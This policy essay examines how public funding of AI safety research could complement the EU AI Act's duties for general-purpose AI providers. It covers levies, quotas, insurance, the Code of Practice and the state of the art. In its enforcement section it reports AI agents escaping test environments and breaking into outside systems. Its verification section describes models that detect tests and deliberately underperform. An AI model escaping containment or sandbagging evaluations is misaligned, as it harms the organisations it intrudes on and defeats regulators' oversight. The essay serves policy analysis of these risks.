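# Public funding of safety research as a complement to binding rules for general-purpose AI in Europe

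## What must developers of general-purpose AI already do, and what can public money add?

A general-purpose AI model can do many different kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their own products. Familiar examples are the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Governments that want these models to be safer can impose legal duties on the companies that develop them. They can also fund safety research, which finds, measures or reduces the harm a model can do. The European Union has imposed duties through the AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Whether it is worth funding research as well depends first on what those duties do and don't cover.

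### Two tiers of duty

The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model is close to the everyday one. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* summarises it as a model that shows significant generality, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into various downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. The duties fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market. According to the European Commission, they apply whether or not the provider is based in the EU.

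Since 2 August 2025 every provider has had four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out in full:

- draw up technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
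- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its trained parameters are exempt from the first two duties but not the others. The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

These four duties cover disclosure and copyright, and do not require anyone to make a model less dangerous. The safety duties apply to the upper tier, models with "systemic risk", which means the possibility of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this tier covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, with computing power used as a proxy. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* gives the threshold as a training run of more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which the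 Commission can change as the technology develops. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds, such as evaluated capabilities, number of users or access to tools.

The provider of an upper-tier model must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists two more duties from the Commission's guidelines: evaluating the model, including through adversarial testing (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it), and protecting the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

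The law requires providers in this upper tier to evaluate their models and mitigate risks, but it does not specify which tests or safeguards to use. In places it refers only to the state of the art, meaning the best methods available at the time.

### The Code of Practice and the AI Office

The Code of Practice fills in some of that detail. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with many parties, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only providers in the upper tier. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories.

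Providers must meet the legal duties behind the Code whether or not they sign it. Until the EU has a harmonised standard (a technical norm that gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance), a provider can rely on the Code to show that it complies. A provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance, which the European Commission then assesses. The Code is therefore the easier option for most companies, and the Commission reports that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed.

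The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers. For the first year it could only hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand information and access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission still describes the dialogues as its first choice and the formal powers as the fallback.

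The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to require a provider to put risk mitigations in place only if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. Someone therefore has to run an evaluation good enough to support that finding and withstand a challenge from a company that knows the model far better than the regulator does.

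The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The EUR 15 million ceiling therefore applies only to providers with a turnover below EUR 500 million, while one with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, supplying misleading information, or refusing access to a model. It must hear the provider first and take into account the provider's commitments under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

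### What has happened since August 2026

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August, only three weeks after the Office's powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely because Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August falls on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn.

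According to Mondaq, there were two sets. One concerned safety and security, particularly outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

This followed a series of incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), a misconfiguration at a testing partner had given the models a real internet connection. The Commission later sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which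 had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) dates these questions to 6 November.

No fine or order restricting a model had been made public by early December 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported at the time, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

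A case would have to show that the Act covers the escapes, which happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether it does, because the Act exempts some research before a model reaches the market. Virkkunen maintains that the rules apply over a model's whole life cycle. Bloomberg's sources suggested a narrower argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument seems safer because it relies on a duty the providers clearly have, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

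Virkkunen also told ECO and other journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, she said, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. A duty to report covers only incidents that somebody notices. A bigger fine might make a developer look harder, but developing a monitoring method that doesn't exist yet takes research.

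Several civil society groups reach a related conclusion in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They argue that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves and that the EU should build the capacity to verify it. The signatories campaign for strict enforcement, but Virkkunen's remarks suggest a similar conclusion. The Commission has started to build this capacity. It is working on its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German news site Heise, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. Still, part of what the groups ask for is staff and equipment to run existing tests, which should come from an enforcement budget and not be counted as research.

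### What counts as safety research

Safety research produces new knowledge or tools for finding, measuring or reducing harm. A clear example would be a study of whether a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, together with a method for detecting when it does. Capability research aims to make models able to do more. A new training technique that lets a model solve harder programming problems is capability research, even if a safety team invented it. Routine compliance testing applies a known method to a new model. A provider that runs an established set of cyberattack tests before a release and records the scores in its documentation is meeting its legal duty, but it isn't producing new knowledge about how to test.

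The difference between research and compliance testing matters for public spending. If the state pays for tests that the law already requires of the provider, it saves the company money and gains no new knowledge.

The line between safety and capability is harder to draw because it depends on purpose, and the same work can serve both. For example, to tell which models are dangerous, a regulator needs something like a new, harder test of whether a model can break into computer networks unaided. But a developer can use the same tasks, with automatic scoring, to train a model to get better at breaking in. This is a capability spillover, where work meant for safety makes models more capable. Which side a project helps depends more on who holds the tasks than on how the grant application described them. The project stays mostly on the safety side if the AI Office keeps the tasks closed and publishes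 only the results, but if they go on a public website with the scoring code, it's hard to say whether the project has helped safety or capability more.

### Ways of paying for it

A government that wants such research can buy it in several forms, and each gets it something different.

Grants go to the research groups whose proposals the funder finds most promising. They pay for effort, so the money is due even if the idea fails. Grants therefore suit questions whose answers nobody can yet describe, such as why a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, works largely this way. The funder usually gets published findings that anyone can use, but has little claim on a finished tool that a regulator could run within months.

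When a public authority needs a tool, it can use procurement. It specifies what it needs, such as software that checks a provider's reported training compute against data centre records, and pays a contractor to deliver it by a set date. It can insist on maintenance, confidentiality and the right to modify the code. But it has to know what to ask for, and if it writes the specification badly, it will get the wrong tool.

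Prizes leave the method open, and the state pays only for success. Many teams may try at their own expense, though small university groups may be unable to afford it. The winning condition is difficult to set, because a judge must be able to check it and entrants must not be able to meet it by a trick. "The best detector of hidden sabotage on this closed set of models" might work, but "the safest model" would not.

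An in-house institute gives the state permanent staff who can examine a confidential model, respond within days of an incident and tell officials when a provider's explanation isn't credible. A project team that dissolves after three years can't do that. However, setting up an institute is awkward to reverse, and the institute must recruit from the same small pool of people as the developers.

Finally, a government can provide computing power. Experiments on large models need more of it than most universities own, so some studies may be possible only with free time on a public supercomputer. But computing time does not cover salaries or give researchers access to companies' unpublished models. Without that access, they can work only on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

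Funders can combine these forms. An institute may learn from its own work what a useful test would look like and then put the software for it out to tender, and a grant is often useless unless it comes with compute.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two policies complements if each is worth more when the other is in place. Speed limits and reliable speed cameras are complements, for example, because the cameras help police enforce the limits. Two policies are substitutes if each is worth less when the other is in place, just as a second smoke alarm adds little in a room that already has one.

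Public research funding could support binding rules or become a substitute for them. The Commission's power to require mitigations depends on evaluations, so better evaluations would make that power easier to use, and the power gives developers a reason to care about the results. But ministers might fund research to look active while they delay enforcement, or developers might cite public programmes as a reason for lighter duties. The case for funding therefore depends on whether it would strengthen the rules, which kinds of research would strengthen them most, and how much of that work the EU and European governments have already paid for.

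## Why not leave safety research to the developers, or make them pay for it?

Developers know their own models better than anyone, and they have far more computing power than a university. They also gain from safer products, because customers avoid a model that embarrasses them. A government could therefore leave safety research to the developers, or make them pay for more of it, and spend public money on something else.

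### Why developers may do too little

A company pays the full cost of its research but often collects only part of the benefit. Economists call the benefit to others a knowledge spillover. Suppose a method for detecting whether a model hides its abilities would cost EUR 10 million to develop and would save each of five developers EUR 4 million. The work is worth doing because together they would gain EUR 20 million, but no single developer will pay 10 million to gain 4 million, and each would rather wait for a rival to publish. The EUR 20 million also excludes the benefit to people who aren't customers of these companies but could be harmed by a dangerous model.

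The EUR 10 million cost is the same whether one company or five use the method, and the developer must pay it before knowing whether the method works. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that spillovers and upfront costs are reasons why the leading AI companies do too little safety research, and that a race for market share distorts their research budgets. The companies also share a reputation, so a serious accident at one could damage the whole industry, as the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident damaged nuclear power. But each company has reason to count only its own losses when it decides on precautions.

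The race affects even a company that takes the risks seriously. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to slow the release of new capabilities. Yet The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that Anthropic has since released a new model to keep pace with OpenAI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. This doesn't show that Anthropic neglects safety research, but it suggests that the main cost of a long study may be the delay, because a company that holds up a release by three months loses three months of sales while its rivals carry on.

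### How far the market corrects this

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing companies. The paper's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and it may have to pay a penalty. The provider doesn't bear these losses directly, but it can charge the agencies more for a model that causes fewer of them.

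The provider moves first and decides how much safety data to collect and train on. It then negotiates an access fee with each agency separately. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for, using its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost per unit of output, before the access fee, is

c = a + b / N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, N is the amount of useful safety data, b is how much accidents cost, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. The agency's own examples count in full, but the provider's are less relevant to travel bookings, so n of them count only as n^ρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1.

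Each agency adds its own examples to the provider's until it reaches its target for N, the point at which another example would cost more than it saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten agencies with a target of 300 each, that ρ is one half, and that an agency's example costs 40 times as much as the provider's. If the provider collects 10,000 examples, they are worth 100 of an agency's own, so each agency collects another 200. If the provider collects 40,000, they are worth 200, and each agency needs only 100 more.

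Collecting 40,000 examples instead of 10,000 is cheaper overall. In units of the provider's cost per example, the provider spends 30,000 more and the ten agencies together save 40,000. But if the agencies pay by subscription and the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider recovers only half of that saving, or 20,000, through higher fees, so it stops at 10,000 examples. The agencies would jointly be willing to pay the provider to collect more, but each negotiates alone.

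This is the underinvestment that Tsoy identifies, but it does not always make products less safe. In the example, the chatbots end up equally safe either way because the agencies make up the difference, though the market wastes money. Products end up less safe only where the provider should have gone beyond the agencies' target and didn't. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, but it also lowers their profits and so leaves them less to invest.

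Tsoy then adds a legal minimum. If the law requires each agency's chatbot to reach 250, nothing changes, because the agencies already reach 300. A minimum of 400 makes them collect more data, and the provider doesn't cut back in response. The AI Act is closer to a minimum for the provider. If the law requires the provider to collect 40,000 examples, the agencies collect fewer, the products stay as safe as before, and the industry's combined profit rises. But the provider's own profit falls, and a strict enough minimum drives it out of the market. Agencies may also give up on the model if their minimum is too strict.

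Neither kind of minimum makes products less safe in this model. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which weak regulation does make them less safe. He attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its omission of competition and bargaining. The disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on either model to predict the effect of a weak rule.

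Tsoy covers everyday errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. He also assumes that the regulator can audit perfectly, which the AI Office cannot yet do. His main model has only one provider, so it leaves out knowledge spillovers between developers. His results therefore support leaving much of the routine work of making products safer to the companies that sell them, but they are weaker evidence about general methods that every developer could use.

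The market's incentive also weakens as the harm grows. A travel agency notices when it loses a customer, but its fees don't reflect harm to people outside the transaction. A court also can't make a company pay more than it owns. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, much less than a serious pandemic would cost. A developer that considers only its own finances would therefore take too little care to prevent a loss on that scale, even if it were certain to be held liable.

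### What developers already spend

Developers do fund safety research, but the figures are scarce and hard to compare. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety during one week in 2026. The estimate relies on best-effort labels.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Gan calculates from the company's filing that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which include research, model development, internal use and free users. If all of that 73% was research and the week was typical, a rough estimate is that safety work used about $390 million of computing power in those six months.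 Salaries would add to that figure.

A share of computing power also doesn't measure everything a company gives up for safety. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Such a delay may cost more than a research team, but it does not appear in any research budget.

Anthropic is probably not typical, though. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post from January, describes a common view in the AI safety community that Anthropic devotes the most resources to safety, followed by Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and then by Meta and Mistral. To check this ranking, the author collected the titles and dates of the companies' published research, had a language model sort the titles into safety and other work, and estimated how each company's safety share changed over time.

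Counting titles is a poor way to measure effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* warns against comparing DeepMind's index of papers with the blog posts that OpenAI and Anthropic choose for their websites. A more serious problem, raised by a commenter on the LessWrong version, is that the leading developers rarely publish research that would help rivals build more capable models. A count of publications therefore probably overstates safety's share of their work. Better figures would have to come from the companies' own accounts.

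### Spending quotas

If developers spend too little, the law could require them to spend more. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in the journal *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The year before, OpenAI had voluntarily pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over four years, to research on keeping superhuman AI under control. More recently the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for "transparent safety research".

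These percentages are not directly comparable. Bengio and his co-authors count money, including salaries, while OpenAI counted a stock of computing power that was growing quickly. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research computing alone. A law would have to pick one of these measures, and the choice could change the size of the obligation severalfold.

A third would be a very large amount on any of them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If about half of that went to research and development, as Gan reports for 2025, a one-third quota would direct around $8 billion to safety from OpenAI's computing budget alone, far more than a public programme is likely to provide.

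It is hard to decide which work should count toward a safety investment quota. Tsoy's examples of safety investment include reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers. Developers use it both to stop models from giving harmful answers and to make them more helpful. If all of this work counted, a developer could meet much of the quota without changing anything, but if none of it counted, the developer would have a reason to cut work that makes models safer.

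An auditor would struggle to settle such cases from outside. Gan notes that regulators can detect large amounts of computing power, and that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder. Anthropic states in its filing that it plans computing power as one pool and does not assess it by individual workload, so even a cooperative company may lack the records an auditor would need.

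A quota also lets the developer choose the topic and does not oblige it to share the results. A company could meet its quota with work that only it can use, and the spillover problem would remain. The AI Futures Project's requirement that the research be transparent would help, at least for results that are safe to publish.

### Levies and supervisory fees

With a levy, developers pay but a public body decides what to fund. The economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper on spending to reduce AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should pay for safety research. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the industry could finance part of a subsidy for safety investment.

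Even a 1% levy on the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing power would raise $500 million a year. But a tax on computing would also make safety research more expensive, and exempting that research would bring back the problem of deciding what counts as safety research.

The EU would face an extra difficulty, because a developer can train a model in the United States and sell it in Europe. A levy on chips installed in the EU would miss that training and give companies a reason to build their data centres elsewhere. A levy on turnover would be harder to avoid. The AI Act already uses worldwide turnover to calculate fines, so the Commission will need to know the figure. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a 0.1% levy would have raised about $16 million from it in those six months. That wouldn't be enough to train a large model, but it could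 pay for many research teams.

The closest EU precedent is the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission charges the largest online platforms and search engines a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. A similar fee for providers of general-purpose models could pay for the AI Office's evaluators and test environments. It would be harder to use for open-ended research, because a company could object that it was paying for work unrelated to its own supervision.

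### Compulsory insurance

A government could also require developers to insure against the harm their models cause. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurers can act as private regulators. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to inspect its clients, charge careless ones more and turn away those that ignore its standards. Supporters also point to insurers that have funded safety research. But a company may take less care once an insurer pays for its mistakes. In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs that effect.

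He expects the largest benefit for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the product's customers, because the market does least to prevent these. He therefore proposes a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies typically exclude. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its clients, would cover the few major developers. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns.

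A single insurer would deal well with the spillover problem because it would pay for accidents at every developer, and so would gain from a safety method no matter who used it. If the five developers' savings in the earlier example came from fewer insured accidents, the insurer would gain EUR 20 million from research costing EUR 10 million. Several competing insurers would each gain only part of that and might wait for one another to fund the research, as the developers do.

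Insurers would find the cover difficult to price because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Critics whom Trout cites have also found insurers in other fields that charged too little to win customers, or that encouraged clients to hide information. Trout's employer could profit from a mandate, although he states that it did not finance his research. A more basic weakness of insurance as a way to fund research is that the insurer decides how much to spend, and it might find stricter contracts cheaper than new science. A mandate could be worth having for other reasons, but a government that wants a particular study done should not rely on it.

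### Where the computing power would come from

A developer that does more safety research has to take the computing power from something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether it should come from customers or from capability research. In his model, a developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

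At any moment the danger is

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the risk of having models this capable in use, k is the risk that each further advance adds, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Gan assumes that half of the normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a developer also learns from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Nearly tripling that share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore speeds up learning by only about 36%.

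The regulator in the model allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received over the 18 months. If the developer devotes a constant 14.8% of its computing power to safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the developer starts with more than a third and reduces the share over time. Early safety work is more valuable because the knowledge it produces reduces all later danger, and customers lose less because the models they give up are still relatively weak.

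Taking the computing power from capability research slows progress and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. At that 14.8% allocation, each unit taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models, and also for the computing power that capability research no longer needs once the 18 months are over. The harm from this second delay depends on how much of that computing power customers can use. If their share can rise above Gan's threshold of 63.5% of the total, the computing power for extra safety work should come from customers; otherwise, some should come from capability research as well.

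The answer also depends on how the developer initially divides its computing power. If capability research takes more than 64%, it is the cheaper source of computing power for safety work, regardless of what customers can use later. Gan concludes from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that extra safety work should come out of capability research. He acknowledges that the 73% research share behind this conclusion includes free users and internal use, so the true share could be below 64%.

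Gan describes all these numbers as a conditional scenario built on judgements about risk, not as estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. If the full-speed probability is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The threshold stays the same, so the comparison between sources is more robust than the probabilities. But the model has only one regulated developer and assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce how that developer uses its computing power. The AI Office has no such control, and a rival outside its reach might not slow down.

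For a government considering a quota, the more useful result may be that the effect of a larger safety share depends heavily on the quality of the research. Gan also tests a constant safety share of 14.5% at different levels of research productivity. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the larger share lowers the full-speed probability only from 97.9% to 96.8%. When research is one and a half times as productive, it lowers the probability from 51% to 31%. A quota can increase the computing power that goes to safety, but it achieves little if nobody knows how to use that power well.

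### What would still need public money

Developers should keep paying to make their own products safer and to run the tests the law requires. They have the models, and Tsoy's results suggest the market already rewards some of this work.

The case for public funding is stronger when a developer would gain little from the research or might prefer not to know the result, as with a test that could show its safety claims to be wrong. The AI Office would be in a weak position if it had to investigate a provider using only methods developed by that provider. A quota would not solve this, because the developer would still choose the projects. A levy could, if a public body spent the proceeds independently of the companies that paid.

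In Tsoy's model, a provider invests in safety because it can charge a higher access fee for a safer product. The developer of an open-weight model charges no access fee, so it lacks this incentive, and it cannot control what others do to the model after its release. Outside researchers can already study such models, so a public grant can pay for the whole project.

To design quotas or tax exemptions, governments would need research into how far safety work also speeds up capability. In Gan's comparison of fixed rules, not knowing this raises the probability of catastrophe by as much as 5.9 percentage points. Developers have little reason to produce a measure of it, because the measure would restrict what they can count towards a quota. Governments would have to fund that work before they could write the rule, so the first money would have to come from existing research budgets.

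## How could research funding make binding rules work better?

The AI Act's safety duties work better when better tests and safeguards are available. Better research can raise the standard developers must legally meet, help the AI Office check their claims, and make compliance cheaper. The rules can also help research, because they give developers a reason to use its results and can require them to let outsiders study their models.

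### Duties that tighten as research advances

*Article 55* of the AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act refers to the state of the art because a list of particular tests would soon be out of date.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers accept as the best. If every provider used the same weak test for hacking skills, that test would be best practice. But if a university group had shown that another test works better, the better test would be the state of the art. Providers therefore can't keep the standard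 low by agreeing among themselves.

Providers that sign the Code commit to using at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate a model, work out how it could cause harm, and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. The same standard applies when they try to bring out a model's full abilities and test whether its safeguards hold up under attack.

The wording is looser for the safeguards themselves, which must be "appropriate". That can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. The Code's recitals say appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A better test therefore changes a provider's duties more directly than a better safeguard does. A better test can also force a provider to replace a safeguard, because one that fails under a new kind of attack may no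 longer be robust enough to count as appropriate.

Publicly funded research can tighten a provider's duties under the Code without any change in the law. For example, a university group might find a way to reveal hacking skills in AI models that existing tests miss. A provider that has signed the Code will already have sent the AI Office a report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable. If the new method gives the provider reasonable grounds to think this explanation no longer holds, it must update the report and repeat the full risk assessment. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model before proceeding.

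This could happen within months. The Code requires updates within a "reasonable amount of time" after the provider learns of the problem, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. But the provider judges whether the new method undermines its earlier assessment, and may disagree that the new test is better. It also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Article 55 also requires standardised protocols, and a newly published method is not yet a standard. If the EU takes years to revise a harmonised standard, the presumption of compliance under Article 55 could protect a provider that still uses an outdated test. Research funding should therefore also pay for turning results into protocols that others can follow, and for revising the standard when a better method appears.

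### Who decides what the state of the art is

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to decide which measures qualify as state of the art. The 17 authors, one of whom helped lead the drafting of the Code, argue that the answer should come from scientific debate among a wide group of experts and not from the providers alone. They propose that, to qualify, a measure should be available, proportionate and verifiable.

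A measure is available if providers can feasibly adopt it. A method that has worked only on a small model in a university laboratory might not count as available until somebody shows that it works on a large one. Showing this costs more than the original experiment and may produce nothing new to publish, so researchers are unlikely to do it without funding.

To be proportionate, a measure must be effective enough to justify the burden it places on the provider. Methods that take less work can therefore lead to stricter duties. If a thorough test takes a team of specialists half a year, a provider can argue that requiring it is disproportionate. That argument becomes much weaker once research has cut the time to a week.

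Verifiability requires that independent people can examine the evidence and reproduce the results. A developer has little reason to pay outsiders to repeat a rival's experiments, so public grants are well suited to funding such replications.

The Future Society (2026), a think tank that co-wrote the memo, describes how the process could work. Anyone, from a provider to a university, could submit evidence to the AI Office through a secure channel. The AI Office would assess it, with help from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts if needed, and record the accepted measures in a register that restricts access to sensitive details. Researchers could then see which gaps remain, whereas the existing taskforce of signatories informs only the providers.

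A register could also entrench the methods on it. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004), a paper on technology and environmental policy, warns that government support for one technology can hold back a better one. The Code's recitals offer some protection by recognising alternative methods that a provider can show to be at least as safe and more efficient. But the AI Office would still need to remove outdated entries, which is less rewarding than adding new ones.

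All of this requires people at the AI Office who follow the research. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that staff constantly faced urgent deadlines and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They asked for a foresight unit and for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The AI Office may have hired more people since July 2025, but the warning applies to any research programme meant to influence enforcement, because a new test has no legal effect if neither the provider nor the regulator notices it.

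### Checking what developers claim

Providers that sign the Code give the AI Office a lot of information. Their report on each model must include all evaluation results relevant to its systemic risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more.

A provider can report its test results honestly and still be wrong about what its model can do. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects a test and deliberately does badly. The provider would then have accurate records of misleadingly low scores, and an inspector who read them would find nothing wrong. To discover the problem, the AI Office would need a method for detecting such behaviour that it trusted enough to contradict the company.

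Better tests would also give providers a reason to evaluate their models carefully before any inspection, if they expect the AI Office to repeat the evaluations. If the AI Office can't repeat them, a careless provider's report may look as convincing as a careful one's.

Research funding can also help supply the outside evaluators whom the Code requires. A signatory must appoint qualified independent evaluators unless its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions. A shortage of evaluators weakens this duty, because a signatory may go ahead without them if it has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk.

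Public money could train more evaluators and help them stay independent. Under the European Commission's definition, an independent evaluator must not depend financially on the provider. A small organisation that gets most of its income from testing one company's models could struggle to meet that condition. With long-term public funding, it could afford to lose the contract.

Training researchers takes time, however. Jaffe and colleagues note that the number of qualified scientists changes little in the short run, so part of any increase in research spending raises wages instead of producing more research. They suggest combining research subsidies with support for education. The same problem is likely in AI safety, where qualified people are scarce. A large grant programme that began without funding for doctoral students could mainly move researchers from one employer to another.

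### Cheaper compliance

In environmental policy, a new technology that lowers the cost of removing pollution makes an existing target cheaper to meet and a stricter target worth setting. Both effects could apply to AI safety.

Time is one of the larger costs, because a delayed release means lost sales. Under the Code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. A method that gave equally reliable results in one week could save three weeks whenever a release has to wait for the evaluation.

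Safeguards can also make a model less useful. A filter that blocks every question about viruses makes it harder to develop a biological weapon, but also harder to study a vaccine. The Code's recitals describe more precise methods as an advance in the state of the art that takes more technical effort. If research could make such filters more precise, they would block fewer legitimate questions, and developers would have less reason to resist the rule.

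Free tools would help small providers most. A company with billions in revenue can spread the cost of building a test over many products, while a young European company may have only one model. The Code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies and lets them ask the AI Office for support. Publicly funded tools would reduce the need for simplified compliance, which matters because a small company's model can still be dangerous.

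Companies won't necessarily use a method just because it is cheap. The US Department of Energy has offered small and medium-sized companies free energy audits, in which university engineers recommend projects that should save money. According to Jaffe and colleagues, the companies carry out only about half of these projects, so a lack of information cannot be the only reason they pass up the savings. A safety method often saves its user nothing because the benefit goes to other people, so voluntary adoption would probably be even lower. Research on safety methods therefore needs to be backed by binding rules.

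### How rules create demand and access

Environmental rules encourage companies to develop cleaner technology by increasing demand for it. The inventor captures only part of the benefit, but that part grows with demand. A duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations could likewise encourage companies to develop better tests by increasing demand for them.

The market would be small, though. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. A manufacturer of pollution filters may be able to sell to thousands of factories, but a company that makes tests for the most capable AI models would have about 15 customers at most, and the tests would be used on those customers' own models. Rules alone are therefore less likely to generate enough private research, which strengthens the case for public funding.

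Rules can also give researchers access to models. After a model goes on sale, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning these versions write out before they answer. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure procedure and meet a few other conditions, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

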